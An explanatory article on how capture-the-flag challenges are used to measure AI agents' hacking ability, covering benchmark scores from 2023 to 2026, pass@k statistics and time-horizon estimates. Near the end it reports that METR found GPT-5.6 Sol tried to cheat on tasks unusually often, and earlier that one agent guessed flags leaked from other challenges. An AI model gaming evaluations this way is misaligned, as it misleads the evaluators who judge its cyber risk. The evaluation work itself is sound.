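# Capture-the-flag challenges as a measure of what AI agents can do in penetration testing

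## What capture-the-flag challenges are and how an AI agent is tested on them

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security exercise named after the outdoor game. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, in a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness, and the solver has to use the weakness to get the string. Flags usually follow a fixed pattern, such as a competition's initials followed by text in curly brackets, so that solvers can recognise them. The first widely recognised contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and universities, companies and military academies have since adopted CTFs for teaching and recruitment.

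Since 2023, AI companies, academics and government institutes have tested AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. These groups want to know whether an agent could do the work of a penetration tester, who breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find and report its weaknesses, or of an intruder, who has no permission. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens security, and an exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it.

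### Formats and categories

Competitions come in two main formats. In a jeopardy contest, the organisers publish a set of stand-alone challenges, each worth points, and every solved challenge yields one flag. In an attack-defence contest, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed services. It has to keep its copy working and repair the flaws while stealing flags from the other teams' copies.

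Tests of AI agents mostly use jeopardy challenges because these stand-alone puzzles need no rival teams and start from exactly the same state every time. They also have nobody defending them. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions. Two were defensive contests, where human attackers could adapt to what Claude did, and the other five had a fixed set of challenges.

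Collections usually sort challenges by the skill each one needs. The descriptions below, except the one of forensics, follow OpenAI's December 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.2.

- Web exploitation: the flag sits on a machine that runs flawed software, and the solver attacks that software over the network.
- Cryptography: the solver receives an encrypted flag, or faces a remote system that guards the flag with cryptography.
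- Reverse engineering: the solver takes apart a finished program to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": the solver finds inputs that make a running program misbehave and expose the flag.
- Forensics: the solver searches a disk image, a memory dump or a record of network traffic for traces of the flag.

Most collections also have a miscellaneous category. The challenges are heavily technical. Published solutions to past challenges mostly cover subjects such as cryptography and network security, and seldom cover deceiving people, which is how many real intrusions begin.

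### What a penetration test includes

The US standards agency NIST, in its technical guide to security testing, defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security of an application, system or network. Most of these tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. NIST divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery because they can see more of the network from each foothold. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), a guide for the firms that sell penetration tests and the businesses that buy them, has seven stages, with separate ones for threat modelling (working out who might attack the organisation and what they would be after) and for the work that follows a successful break-in. The table merges the two schemes.

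| Stage | What a penetration tester does | What is left of it in a typical jeopardy challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agrees targets, dates, permitted methods and emergency contacts with the client | Nothing; the organiser has already fixed the target |
| Reconnaissance | Finds the machines, services, software versions and sometimes the staff | Little; the description names the file or server |
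| Vulnerability analysis | Compares what is running with known flaws and looks for new ones | Central, and the solver knows that a flaw exists |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to confirm that it is real, while trying not to break anything | Central, on a disposable copy |
| Post-exploitation | Gains further access, moves to other machines, establishes what an intruder could reach | Usually nothing; the flag ends the exercise |
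| Reporting | Describes the weaknesses, rates the risk, recommends repairs | Nothing beyond the flag itself |

Scoping and reporting are a large part of a penetration tester's job. The scoping section of PTES covers address ranges, third parties, acceptable pretexts for deceiving staff, emergency contacts and payment terms. The standard also includes both a business report and a technical report, because a test without a defined report "would be useless". An agent can have a perfect CTF record without ever having explained what was wrong with a system or how to fix it.

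Even the two stages that remain in a CTF differ from those of a real penetration test. A CTF solver knows that there is a way in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and added a solution script to each to make sure that it was solvable. A tester facing a company's network does not know whether there is a way in, and may spend days on a system with nothing to find. Mistakes in a CTF also do no harm, whereas NIST warns that a penetration test can damage systems or put them out of action, and that even experienced testers never fully remove this risk. Finally, a jeopardy challenge cannot measure whether defenders would notice an attack, which is one purpose of a penetration test.

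A CTF can be harder than a real penetration test. Designers build hard challenges to hold up skilled teams for hours, while NIST lists misconfigured settings first among the weaknesses testers commonly exploit and describes them as usually easy to exploit. An agent that fails at elaborate puzzles might therefore still cause trouble on badly run networks. The usual worry, though, is that CTF-style tests overestimate what agents can do in the real world. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that they tend to do so.

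### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. In early work on AI penetration testing, as He and colleagues recount, a human operator ran the commands that the model suggested and relayed the results. A scaffold automates this work. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and limits. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal description of such a set-up for coding tasks in general, in which each submission receives a score between 0 and 1, and named CTFs as a natural extension.

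1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the description of the challenge, the names of any files and the address of any server.
2. The model writes a response that contains a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sealed-off environment and collects the output, error messages included. This output is the observation.
4. The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the model's memory, and the model writes its next command.
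5. When the model has something that looks like the flag, it submits it, and a small program compares the submission with the stored answer.
6. If the agent reaches a limit on turns, text or money before it submits the right string, the attempt counts as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues write the cycle as three operations. At step *t* the agent turns its memory *m* into a response *r* and an action *a*; the environment, in state *s*, carries out the action and returns an observation *o*; and the memory takes in both:

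*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ = Act(*m*ₜ)

*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

In one study, the agent worked in a container (a lightweight, isolated virtual computer) running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. The target ran in a separate container that the agent could reach only over the network. In one challenge, the researchers gave the agent a copy of the target's source code with a dummy flag and put the real flag only on the server, so that the agent could not find it just by reading the files.

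The tools given to an agent can be very simple. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports tests in which the agent had a command line, the programming language Python and a tool for submitting up to three answers per challenge. The checker looked for text matching the flag, ignoring differences in capitalization.

Limits vary far more than tools do. Zhang and colleagues stopped their agent after 15 turns and let it read at most 6,000 tokens (word pieces) at a time. The security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per challenge in its tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a limit of $3 of model use per attempt. Other evaluators set a token budget, which caps how much text a model may process in one attempt. A score therefore reflects the model, its scaffold and its limits together, and the same model can score differently if the software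 around it changes.

### A worked example

A toy cryptography challenge illustrates the loop. It uses RSA, a widely used method of encryption, in its textbook form and with unrealistically small numbers. Somebody who wants to receive secret messages picks two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with a second number *e*. Anyone can then encrypt a message *m*, itself a number, by raising it to the power *e* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Decryption works the same way with a private number *d*, which anyone who knows *p* and *q* can easily calculate. The security depends on how hard it is to recover the primes from *n*.

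For example, a prompt might tell the agent that a file contains an encrypted number and that the flag is the original number, written inside flag{ }.

1. The agent lists the files and prints the one it finds. The observation is three values: *n* = 3233, *e* = 17 and a ciphertext of 2790.
2. A modulus of four digits is small enough to factor by trial division, so the agent calls a factoring tool. Say that the tool is missing and the observation is an error message. The agent writes a few lines of Python instead, which try each possible divisor in turn, and on the next observation it has 3233 = 61 × 53.
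3. It computes (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120, and then looks for the number *d* that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. The answer is 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.
4. It raises 2790 to the power 2753, keeps the remainder after division by 3233, and gets 65. As a check it can encrypt 65 again: 65 to the power 17 leaves 2790.
5. It submits flag{65}. The checker finds a match, the run ends, and the score is 1.

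The numbers are a common teaching example, and a Cornell College course page works through the same calculation. RSA keys in actual use have a modulus of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits, which is too large to factor by trial division. A competition challenge typically uses full-sized numbers but contains a mistake in how its author chose or used them, and the solver has to find that mistake.

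In this example, the agent lost a turn to the missing tool but recovered because it could read the error. A model that had to write out its whole solution in advance would have failed. Memory also matters. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built kept only the original prompt and the last three exchanges. Because the failed tool call took up an exchange, an agent with that memory would have lost the file's contents by the time it came to decrypt them, unless it had copied the numbers into a later response.

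The score also doesn't record how the agent found the flag. There are only 3,233 possible messages here, so an agent could skip the number theory and encrypt each one until it got 2790, and it would still score 1. It would also score 1 if it found the answer in a file that the organiser forgot to delete. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the flag appeared in the output of a command, even if the agent never submitted it. The term flag recovery covers any run in which the correct flag appears, however the agent obtained it.

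### Counting successes

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a challenge in one attempt and fail in the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the attempt and report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard estimator. Make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* successes, and calculate

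pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The score for a whole set of challenges is the average over the set.

The choice of *k* can greatly change an agent's score on the same set of attempts. Suppose an agent solves a challenge once in 16 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 − 15/16, or 6.25%. For pass@12, there are C(16, 12) = 1,820 groups of twelve attempts, and C(15, 12) = 455 of them leave out the one success, so the result is 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. For its CTF tests, the OpenAI system card reports pass@12 from 16 attempts per challenge, as in this example.

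Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With *p* = 1/16 and *k* = 12, it gives 54%, compared with 75% from their own formula. Their formula is right on average over many repetitions but can be far off for any one challenge. If the true chance of success were exactly 1 in 16, the true pass@12 would be 54%, but the formula would give zero about 36% of the time, when all 16 attempts failed, and 75% when exactly one succeeded. Averaging over dozens of challenges removes much of this error from the average, but a pass@12 figure from 16 attempts at a single hard challenge is very rough.

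*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes every attempt is an independent draw from the same model under the same conditions. This assumption fails if the agent carries notes from one attempt into the next, or if nobody resets the target between attempts. A single attempt can also include several guesses. *Beyond Success Rate* averages its score over three runs, which gives an estimate of pass@1, but each run allowed three guesses at the flag.

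The right *k* depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k amounts to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of *k* answers. No such judge exists for most writing tasks, but a CTF has a checker that identifies the correct answer, and an intruder can often tell whether a break-in has worked. A high *k* is therefore less artificial here than elsewhere. On a monitored network, however, the failed attempts before a success may set off alarms. OpenAI gives this as a reason for using pass@1 in a separate test on web application flaws, since defenders can look for repeated attempts and an attacker who needs fewer of them is harder to detect.

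### Why evaluators chose CTFs

Scoring a CTF only requires comparing the submitted flag with the correct one, while scoring a penetration test requires an expert to read the report and judge whether the findings are real and serious. *AgentLSD* (2026) gives as the main argument for using CTFs in research that success is objective, whereas assessments of open-ended security work can depend on judgement, reporting style and partial findings. Researchers can also give the same challenge to many agents and to human solvers under the same conditions. They can change a single detail, such as a planted fake flag, to see whether the agent behaves differently.

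Competitions also provide ways to grade difficulty. OpenAI's in-house expert sorts challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and by December 2025 the company had decided to concentrate on the professional level, partly because its models had become so capable. Zhang and colleagues wanted a less subjective measure, so they used first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. First solve times in their set range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are a much better measure of difficulty than points that an organiser assigned before anyone had tried the challenge. However, they reflect how fast the best team was on the day, rather than a typical professional, and Zhang and colleagues hesitate to compare them across competitions.

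New contests every year bring new challenges, which helps reduce contamination. Contamination occurs when a model scores higher because a challenge or its solution was in its training data. Anthropic says its reasons for entering Claude in live events include avoiding this problem and ranking Claude against students and professionals working on the same challenges.

Because CTF results can be checked automatically, they suit training methods that reward a model for verifiably correct results. He and colleagues find that CTF platforms are now used to train penetration-testing agents as well as to test them. They add that a pass-or-fail score alone cannot show whether a model has become more capable or has only adapted to this style of test. An agent that has practised on thousands of puzzles has probably become somewhat better at both hacking and solving puzzles.

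### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI and hacking often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether an agent can solve a challenge, whether it can carry out a real attack, and whether it makes people more capable.

Recovering a flag shows only that an agent solved that particular challenge, and even that depends on how it got the flag. OpenAI writes that CTF tests cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills" and don't measure the ability to run a whole campaign against messy real systems. Its GPT-5.2 assessment combined them with a test on real web-application flaws and a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines for attempting multi-step attacks. The company treated excellent results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" level of cyber capability. By that reasoning, poor results would keep a model below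 "High", though OpenAI concedes that its scores are probably lower bounds, since a better scaffold might raise them. Recovering flags cannot directly show that a model has reached the company's highest level, "Critical", which a September 2026 post about its Astra model defines by what a model can do to hardened real-world systems. The model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many of them without human help, or plan and execute novel attacks given only a high-level goal.

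Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than without it, and measuring it takes trials with human participants. It can't necessarily be inferred from what an agent does alone. A chatbot that can't run commands will never capture a flag by itself, but it may greatly help a tester who is stuck halfway through a job. An agent that solves hard challenges unaided may add little for an expert who could have solved them anyway, but a lot for a beginner who knows what to ask for.

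## Scores on fixed sets of challenges, 2023 to 2026

Researchers most often test agents on a fixed set of challenges. They collect the challenges from past competitions, package them to run the same way every time, and give them to each new model. Most published scores come from five sets. InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench are public, while OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each run one of their own. When researchers first tried agents on the public sets, in 2023 and 2024, the best agents failed most of the challenges. By mid-2026 the strongest models were close to the maximum on Cybench, OpenAI's set and AISI's hardest tier, and evaluators had begun to look for other tests.

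### InterCode-CTF

In 2023, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, in *Language Agents as Hackers*, assembled 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Two of them solved each challenge on the competition's website, then copied its files into a container and solved it again to make sure an agent could solve it there. They took an average of 3.5 minutes per challenge and up to 15 minutes for the difficult ones, so the set is easy by professional standards. There are 33 challenges in general skills, 27 in reverse engineering, 19 in cryptography and 15 in forensics, but only four in binary exploitation and two in web exploitation, so an agent can score well with little ability to break into systems. The set has few web challenges because many need a browser, which the environment lacked.

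GPT-4 had ten turns per challenge and solved 40 of the 100. It solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks, but only 7 of the 27 in reverse engineering, 4 of the 19 in cryptography and none in binary exploitation. It solved challenges within three or four turns, and none after the fifth. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 couldn't change its approach. If its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small adjustments until the turns ran out.

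Other teams later reported 24 of 81 for Google's Gemini 1.0 and 72 of 100 for an agent called EnIGMA. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%. They declared the set saturated, meaning that scores were too near the maximum to separate strong models. Their best agent used GPT-4o, with OpenAI's o1-preview for planning, and had up to five attempts at each challenge.

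These scores are based on different numbers of challenges. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15, of which 12 depended on unavailable online resources, two required the agent to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched a live website. Even if those 15 counted as failures, their agent would still have solved 81 of 100, twice GPT-4's original total. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a 2025 paper, also describes faults in the set and excludes ten challenges.

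The bigger problem is that the rise from 40% to 95% reflects both better models and better testing. Turtayev and colleagues report that, with the original ten-turn agent design, GPT-4 solved 40 of their 85 challenges in one attempt and 53 with ten attempts, while the newer o1-preview solved 49 in one attempt. Using a newer model in the old set-up therefore accounts for only a small part of the rise. Most of it came from extra attempts, better tools and different prompts. Some may also have come from leaked answers, since one of their agents occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other challenges.

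### NYU CTF Bench

The next set, *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), was larger and harder. It drew on CSAW, an annual security event at New York University whose preliminary round attracts more than 3,000 students and professionals. The team started with 568 challenges and validated 200, dating from 2017 to 2023. Some old challenges ran only with outdated versions of other software, and some had lost files since the competition, so the team checked by hand that each one was still solvable.

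Five models each had five attempts at every challenge, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Based on the published percentages for each category, GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each. Two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none. GPT-4 did best at reverse engineering, where it solved 5 of 51 challenges, and failed all 52 in cryptography.

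The scaffold included a tool for giving up, which was meant to save money on hopeless runs. Giving up accounted for 38% of GPT-4's failures and 53% of Claude 3's. Some of those runs might have succeeded if the agent had kept going, so the scores partly reflect how soon the models quit.

Shao and colleagues also compared the models with the people who entered the 2022 and 2023 contests. Claude 3 would have scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median team's 1,321, but it scored nothing in either round of 2023. No challenge was worth more than 500 points, so three or four solved challenges could have produced the 2022 result. Shao and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to the complexity and varying difficulty of the challenges and to randomness in the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 final came after Claude 3's training data ended, which suggests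 that it may have seen solutions to the earlier challenges. There are too few successes to tell which explanation is right.

Beating the median team could also be easy. In the 2023 qualifying round, GPT-4 scored 300 points, which was above the median of 225 but below the mean of 587. Many of the 1,176 teams evidently scored very little.

### Cybench

Zhang and colleagues wanted harder and more recent challenges, so they took 40 from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Nearly half dated from after December 2023, by which time the training data of seven of their eight models had ended. They chose challenges whose first solve times were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each step up in difficulty multiplies the solve time.

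Their other addition was partial credit. An ordinary CTF score can't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that gets nowhere, so Zhang and colleagues broke each challenge into a series of questions, or subtasks. In one web challenge, the questions ask which file exposes the login details, which file contains a second flaw, what exactly is wrong there, and finally what the flag is. This gives three scores:

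- Unguided performance: whether the agent finds the flag without seeing the questions.
- Subtask-guided performance: whether it finds the flag after working through them.
- Subtask performance: the share of all the questions that it answers correctly.

GPT-4o got four of the five questions right in that web challenge. It named the wrong file for the second flaw but still found the flag, so it scored 1 on the guided measure and 0.8 on subtasks.

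Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score in the first tests, solving 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%). No model working unguided solved a challenge with a first solve time, the time taken by the fastest human team, of more than 11 minutes. The agents solved 73% of the challenges within that limit at least once. This sharp cutoff is good evidence that first solve time reflects difficulty for models as well as people.

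OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions, more than any other model, but found only 10% of the flags unguided. No model solved the hardest challenge, a cryptography problem that took the fastest team almost 25 hours, even when the subtask questions included the type of attack to use. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models struggled to produce the insights that take experts time to work out.

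Anthropic later ran the same test on its own models, and the table combines its results with three of the original ones. The later figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as reported in an online summary of the card's cyber chapter titled *Section 3*. Anthropic's earlier models made 30 attempts at each of Zhang and colleagues' challenges, and Mythos Preview made 10.

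| Model | Challenges | Attempts at each | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 1 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 30 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 30 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 30 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 10 | 100% |

Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges because of limits in its infrastructure, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. A model that solved all 35 would still score 87.5% on the full set even if it failed the other five. The 35 must also include many challenges above the old 11-minute line. About three-quarters of the 40 lie above it if their difficulties are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours.

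It is unclear how much of the rise from 17.5% to 100% reflects greater skill. The 2024 agent had only 15 turns and a short memory, so it probably scored lower than its models could have. Zhang and colleagues published all their code and data, and every challenge comes with a solution script, so later models may have seen the solutions in training. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the whole rise by itself.

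Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about its most capable models. Cybench does not separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, since both have perfect scores (last two rows of the table), but on a test of writing working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, they scored 15.2% and 84.0%, respectively.

### OpenAI's internal set

OpenAI also built its set from public challenges, but chose them more selectively. According to its system card for GPT-5.4, every collegiate or professional challenge must require at least two exploitation steps in sequence and must not be solvable just by copying a textbook example. Because the challenges are public, the set is still as exposed to leaked solutions as the others.

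By July 2026, a model could solve nearly all of the set. *How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity*, by the security company MindFort, quotes OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 Sol as reporting a score of 96.7% on the hardest part of the set, higher than GPT-5.5's.

A high score on this set doesn't necessarily mean high reliability. OpenAI's earlier cards reported pass@12. If the 96.7% is also a pass@12 figure, a model with only about a 25% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt could reach it, since 1 − 0.75¹² is roughly 97%. Real chances vary by challenge, so this is only an illustration. Still, models approach the maximum score much sooner under pass@12 than under pass@1, and two models with the same score near the top may differ greatly in how often they succeed on the first try.

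In September 2026, OpenAI retired the set and CVE-Bench, its test on web-application flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for retiring the set.

### AISI's four tiers

AISI has tested models since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models improved. Its CTF suite has four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

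On the two easier tiers, AISI lets a model process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and averages ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for those from GPT-5 onwards. On the two harder tiers, which include the expert tier, the limit is twenty times higher, at 50 million tokens, and AISI averages five runs for each model. Its published results for the harder tiers begin with models from August 2025.

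Weeks later, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that GPT-5.5 had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of the institute's CTF tasks, although it did slightly worse on a simulated corporate attack. The order of the two models deserves little weight, because scores for "Mythos Preview" come from more than one version of the model. AISI later received a newer version with stronger cyber results.

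By July 2026, scores on the expert tier were also nearing the maximum. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks as 95.0% (plus or minus 9.8 points) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.0% (plus or minus 11.6) for GPT-5.5. The two ranges overlap, and the upper one extends above 100%, so these results alone are not enough to say with confidence that one model is better than the other. No model could complete tasks in this tier until the spring of 2025, and about 15 months later the tier could hardly be used to rank the best models.

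### Time horizons

Scores from different sets of challenges can't be compared directly when the sets differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4's 40% on InterCode-CTF and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.5% on Cybench, for example, don't show which agent was more capable. Time horizons are an attempt at a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

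The usual way to estimate one, which the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks, begins with a pile of results: task lengths, and whether the model succeeded on each run. Models generally fail more often as tasks get longer, so the evaluators fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. It is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

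Here p(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*. The fit supplies *h*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length because going from 5 minutes to 10 is a much bigger step than going from 8 hours to 8 hours and 5 minutes. On this curve, doubling the length of a task always multiplies the odds against success by the same factor.

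To read off the 80% horizon, set p(*t*) to 0.8 and solve for *t*. This requires (*t*/*h*)ᵇ to equal 0.25, so

*t*₈₀ = *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*)

Suppose two models each succeed half the time on two-hour tasks. If *b* is 1 for the first model, its 80% horizon is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes. If *b* is 0.5 for the second, its curve is flatter and its 80% horizon is a sixteenth of two hours, or 7.5 minutes. The second model is less reliable on short tasks but better on long ones, and would complete a third of eight-hour tasks, compared with a fifth for the first. The choice of success rate can therefore change which model seems ahead.

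AISI applies the idea to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses the 80% threshold and caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble those in the suite.

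The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates may be too high or too low, and other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones AISI timed. The top of the scale depends on only six tasks that take eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for those six.

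AISI then plotted the horizons of the most capable models over time and fitted an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. These estimates correspond to growth by factors of about 2.8 and 5.9 per year.

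The drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is large for two estimates made three months apart. AISI treats it as an acceleration, but it also shows how much a trend fitted to a small number of models can move. When the institute recalculated the later estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore doesn't depend heavily on any single model, though that range still covers growth from 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This check can't reveal an error that affects all the models, such as a wrong time for one of the long tasks. METR's results on software tasks provide some outside support, since by AISI's calculation they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

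### Off the top of the scale

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. Under the same token cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it also completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. This is only a rough indication of the size of the jump, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the leading model of its time.

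AISI could not say how far above the trend these two models were, because estimating a horizon requires failures and the models hardly failed. In the formula above, with *b* set to 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 100-hour tasks should complete a 12-hour task 89% of the time, and a model with a 1,000-hour horizon should do so 99% of the time. Six tasks are too few to tell 89% from 99% with any confidence, even though one horizon is ten times the other. AISI estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon, and the upper limits for these two models were very high. It is also unclear whether their results mark a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

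The token cap reduces this problem. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the cap and AISI's deliberately simple scaffold also mean that the horizon understates what an attacker with a larger budget could get from the same model. AISI also finds that extra tokens help recent models more than older ones. If so, the capped trend probably understates the rate of progress as well as the level.

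METR did not consider its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because the model tried to cheat on the tasks unusually often and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

### What replaced the old sets

Agents saturated InterCode-CTF 16 months after its release in August 2023, and Cybench had a perfect score within 20 months of its release. Harder challenges delayed saturation but did not prevent it. Agents might well saturate a new set of the same kind of puzzle at least as quickly.

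The companies have mostly moved to tests built from flaws in real software. OpenAI replaced its CTF set and CVE-Bench with four public tests (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench) and two of its own. Anthropic highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and a Firefox test in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Scores on some of these tests are already nearing the maximum. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, although OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old vulnerabilities inflated the result. AISI has chosen to build larger simulated networks with active defences.

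A saturated set still establishes a minimum level of ability. Cybench results show that the best agents can solve professional-level puzzles, given a clear target and enough attempts. They don't show how much more those agents can do, or whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. The old sets remain useful for testing weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses challenges from InterCode-CTF to test small language models that can run on a user's own hardware, almost two years after the strongest agents had saturated that set.

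## How tools, budgets and agent design change the score

Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Four months later, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reported a median score of 36% on Cybench for six strong models, with each attempt limited to $3 of model use.

Other tests fall in between. *Beyond Success Rate* covers 39 Cybench challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, reports results for 33 whole challenges and separate results for Cybench's subtask questions.

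| Source | Model | Set-up | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 challenges, ten attempts at each | 100% |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | GPT-5.5 | 39 challenges, three attempts at each, $2.10 per attempt | 94.1% |
| *CT0* | GPT-5.5 | 33 challenges, best of three attempts, $40 per challenge | 82% |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 challenges, three attempts at each, $2.10 per attempt | 76.2% |
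| *CT0* | Strongest reference model | 171 subtasks, one attempt at each, small budget | 56.1% |
| *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* | Median of six models | One attempt at each challenge, $3 per attempt | 36% |

### Why the Cybench scores disagree

The $3 cap alone can't explain the 36%, because agents with a lower cap did much better in *Beyond Success Rate*. A larger budget doesn't guarantee a higher score either. GPT-5.5 left six of 33 challenges unsolved with three attempts and $40 for each, but averaged 94.1% in single attempts at $2.10.

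Caps do matter for some models. *Beyond Success Rate* rescored finished runs, counting as failures any that had cost more than $0.80. This cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 74.4% to 55.6% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 86.3% to 76.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 94.0% to 91.5%. The kind of cap matters too. A cap on turns would favor Opus 4.8, which averaged 24 tool calls per attempt, over DeepSeek v4 Flash, which averaged 145 and was still solving challenges after 800. A cap in dollars suits DeepSeek v4 Flash better because it is cheap to run.

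Weak models don't explain the 36%. Five of the six models behind it also appear in *Beyond Success Rate*, where they scored 94.1% (GPT-5.5), 76.2% (Claude Opus 4.8), 73.5% (GLM 5.2), 71.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) and 43.9% (DeepSeek v4 Pro, with a cap of only $0.75). The median of all six would be between 72% and 75%, about twice as high, whatever the sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have scored there.

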